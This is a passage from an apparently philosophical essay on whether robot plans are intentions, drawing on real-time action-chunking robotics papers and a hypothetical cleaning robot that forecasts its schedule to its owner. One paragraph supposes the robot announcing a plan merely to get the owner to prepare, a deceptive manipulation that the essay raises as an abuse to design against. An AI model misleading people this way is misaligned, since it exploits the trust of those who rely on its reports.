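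The practical effect of the favoured actions is less clear. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the network is trained to continue from the fixed actions, and the rest of the old plan has no influence. This version was about as fast and successful as the original at box building and espresso making, and it did better in simulation when delays were long. But the two versions also differ in how they use the fixed actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of favouring later ones.

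*Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) restores the old plan's influence in the trained version. With a short stretch of favoured actions, the program solved 80.9% of simulated tasks, compared with 81.5% when it had only fixed and free ones. A longer stretch lowered this to 78.1% but made movements about 10% less jerky under long delays. On a real sorting task, the version with favoured actions succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and the version without them in 9, but there were too few trials to tell which is better. The old plan's influence seems to make movements smoother, sometimes with a few more failures.

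The program in *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) generates many new blocks and scores each one partly on how well it continues the previous block. It can still choose a block that departs from the old plan if that block does well enough on the rest of the score.

### Telling people what to expect

In all of these designs, only the machine uses its plan. The machine could also tell people or other machines what it currently expects to do. None of the robotics papers tests this, so the case for it rests on argument, and the numbers below are invented.

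Suppose the cleaning robot tells its owner at ten on Sunday morning that it expects to wash the windows at two. It keeps replanning and has no rule that it must do what it said. The owner is deciding whether to take down the curtains. This takes him 15 points of effort and saves him 20 if the robot washes the windows at two, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that happening is above 75%.

The robot's message is useful to him in the way a weather forecast is, even if the robot is not committed to its plan. If little happens on Sundays that would change its choice, a robot that replans every second may still be at the windows at two o'clock on 95% of them.

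But to tell the owner where it will be, the robot has to predict how it will replan instead of announcing its current plan. In the corridor, its first plan was to move 4, 4 and 4 metres, which would have left it 4 metres from the bucket. Even if the owner had left the bucket alone, replanning would have changed the moves to 4, 3 and 2.25 metres, leaving the robot 6.75 metres away.

Now suppose that by noon the gutters look 9 points more valuable than the windows. If the owner has done nothing, the robot should switch. If he has already taken down the curtains, switching would waste 15 points of his effort, so the robot should stick with the windows, provided its designer has made it take the owner's effort into account. If the gutters were overflowing and worth 30 points more, it should switch anyway.

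The announcement has therefore given the robot a reason to keep to the plan. This avoids the bootstrapping objection, because the reason comes from the owner taking down the curtains rather than from the robot's decision alone. A non-refundable ticket gives a traveller a reason to go to Paris in much the same way.

Reliance can have this effect even on a machine that gives no weight to inconveniencing others. Suppose two robots are approaching each other in a corridor. One announces that it expects to pass on the left, although it has almost no preference. The other moves over to leave that side free, which blocks the right. When the first robot replans, it calculates that going left is clearly better. Its plan ruled nothing out when the robot announced it, but the other robot's response has now closed off the right.

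In both cases, the robot still compares its options every time and would switch to a sufficiently good alternative. The plan would begin to constrain its deliberation if the robot stopped comparing them. A designer might have good reason to arrange this, because the robot often cannot tell who has relied on its message or how much they would lose if the plan changed. She could tell it to keep any announced plan for the final hour unless something urgent happens. At half past one, the robot would then ignore the gutters without working out what they were worth. More people would also prepare if the robot were more reliable, so changing the plan would do more harm.

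A robot could abuse this arrangement by announcing that it will wash the windows merely to get the curtains taken down, since the owner's effort, like the billionaire's money, comes before the robot has to do anything. An owner who noticed this would stop preparing. A more honest design could borrow from real-time chunking and have the robot report how firm each part of its plan is. For example, the plan might be fixed for the next ten minutes, likely for the following hour, and open for the rest of the day.

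### Influence without constraint

A plan can be useful without influencing anything, but only if it would influence something in other circumstances. A robot may keep an old plan in case its next calculation fails. The plan is useful even if the calculation never fails, just as a spare tyre is useful on a journey without a puncture. If deleting a plan would change nothing in the machine or outside it, whatever the circumstances, nobody could benefit from having it.

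Influence is weaker than constraint, although the robotics papers do not define the difference in these terms. I suggest that a plan influences a later choice if changing the plan could change what the machine chooses or how long it takes to choose. The plan constrains deliberation if it also leads the machine to leave some options out of the comparison. An old plan used as a warm start influences the robot's search but, in the simple corridor, does not constrain it. The fixed actions in real-time chunking constrain the new block because it has to continue from them.

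To an observer, a strong influence can look like a constraint. A robot that switched jobs only for a gain of a million points would switch as rarely as one with a filter, but it would still have to make every comparison.

The warm start shows that a plan can save work without ruling out any options. Starting from the leftover moves shortens each search, which eases the shortage of time that was Bratman's first reason for planning. A reliable forecast helps with his second reason, coordination. The time saved is limited, however, because the robot still has to search at every step.

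Such a plan is hard to call an intention. At step 1, the robot had not settled on moving 4 metres at step 2, because it was going to reopen the question whatever happened. Lee calls the unused actions predictions, but they predict the robot's behaviour poorly. The plan was to move 4, 4 and 4 metres, and the robot moved 4, 3 and 2.25. The unused actions are more like the moves a chess player works out to choose her next one. She may think, "If I take the bishop, my opponent will take my knight, and then I will move my queen," without having decided to move her queen.

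A plan that the robot will follow if its next calculation fails is better called a "default". The fixed actions are closer to intentions, because the robot will perform them and has to fit its next block around them. But they are fixed only because the next block can't arrive in time to change them. Similarly, someone halfway through a jump has to plan around landing, whether or not she still intends to land.

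At ten, the message about the windows is a forecast, because the robot is still comparing washing them with everything else it could do. By half past one, under the designer's rule, the robot is set to start at two and rejects other jobs without evaluating them. It would then be reasonable to say that the robot intends to wash the windows, but it is no longer free to ignore the plan.
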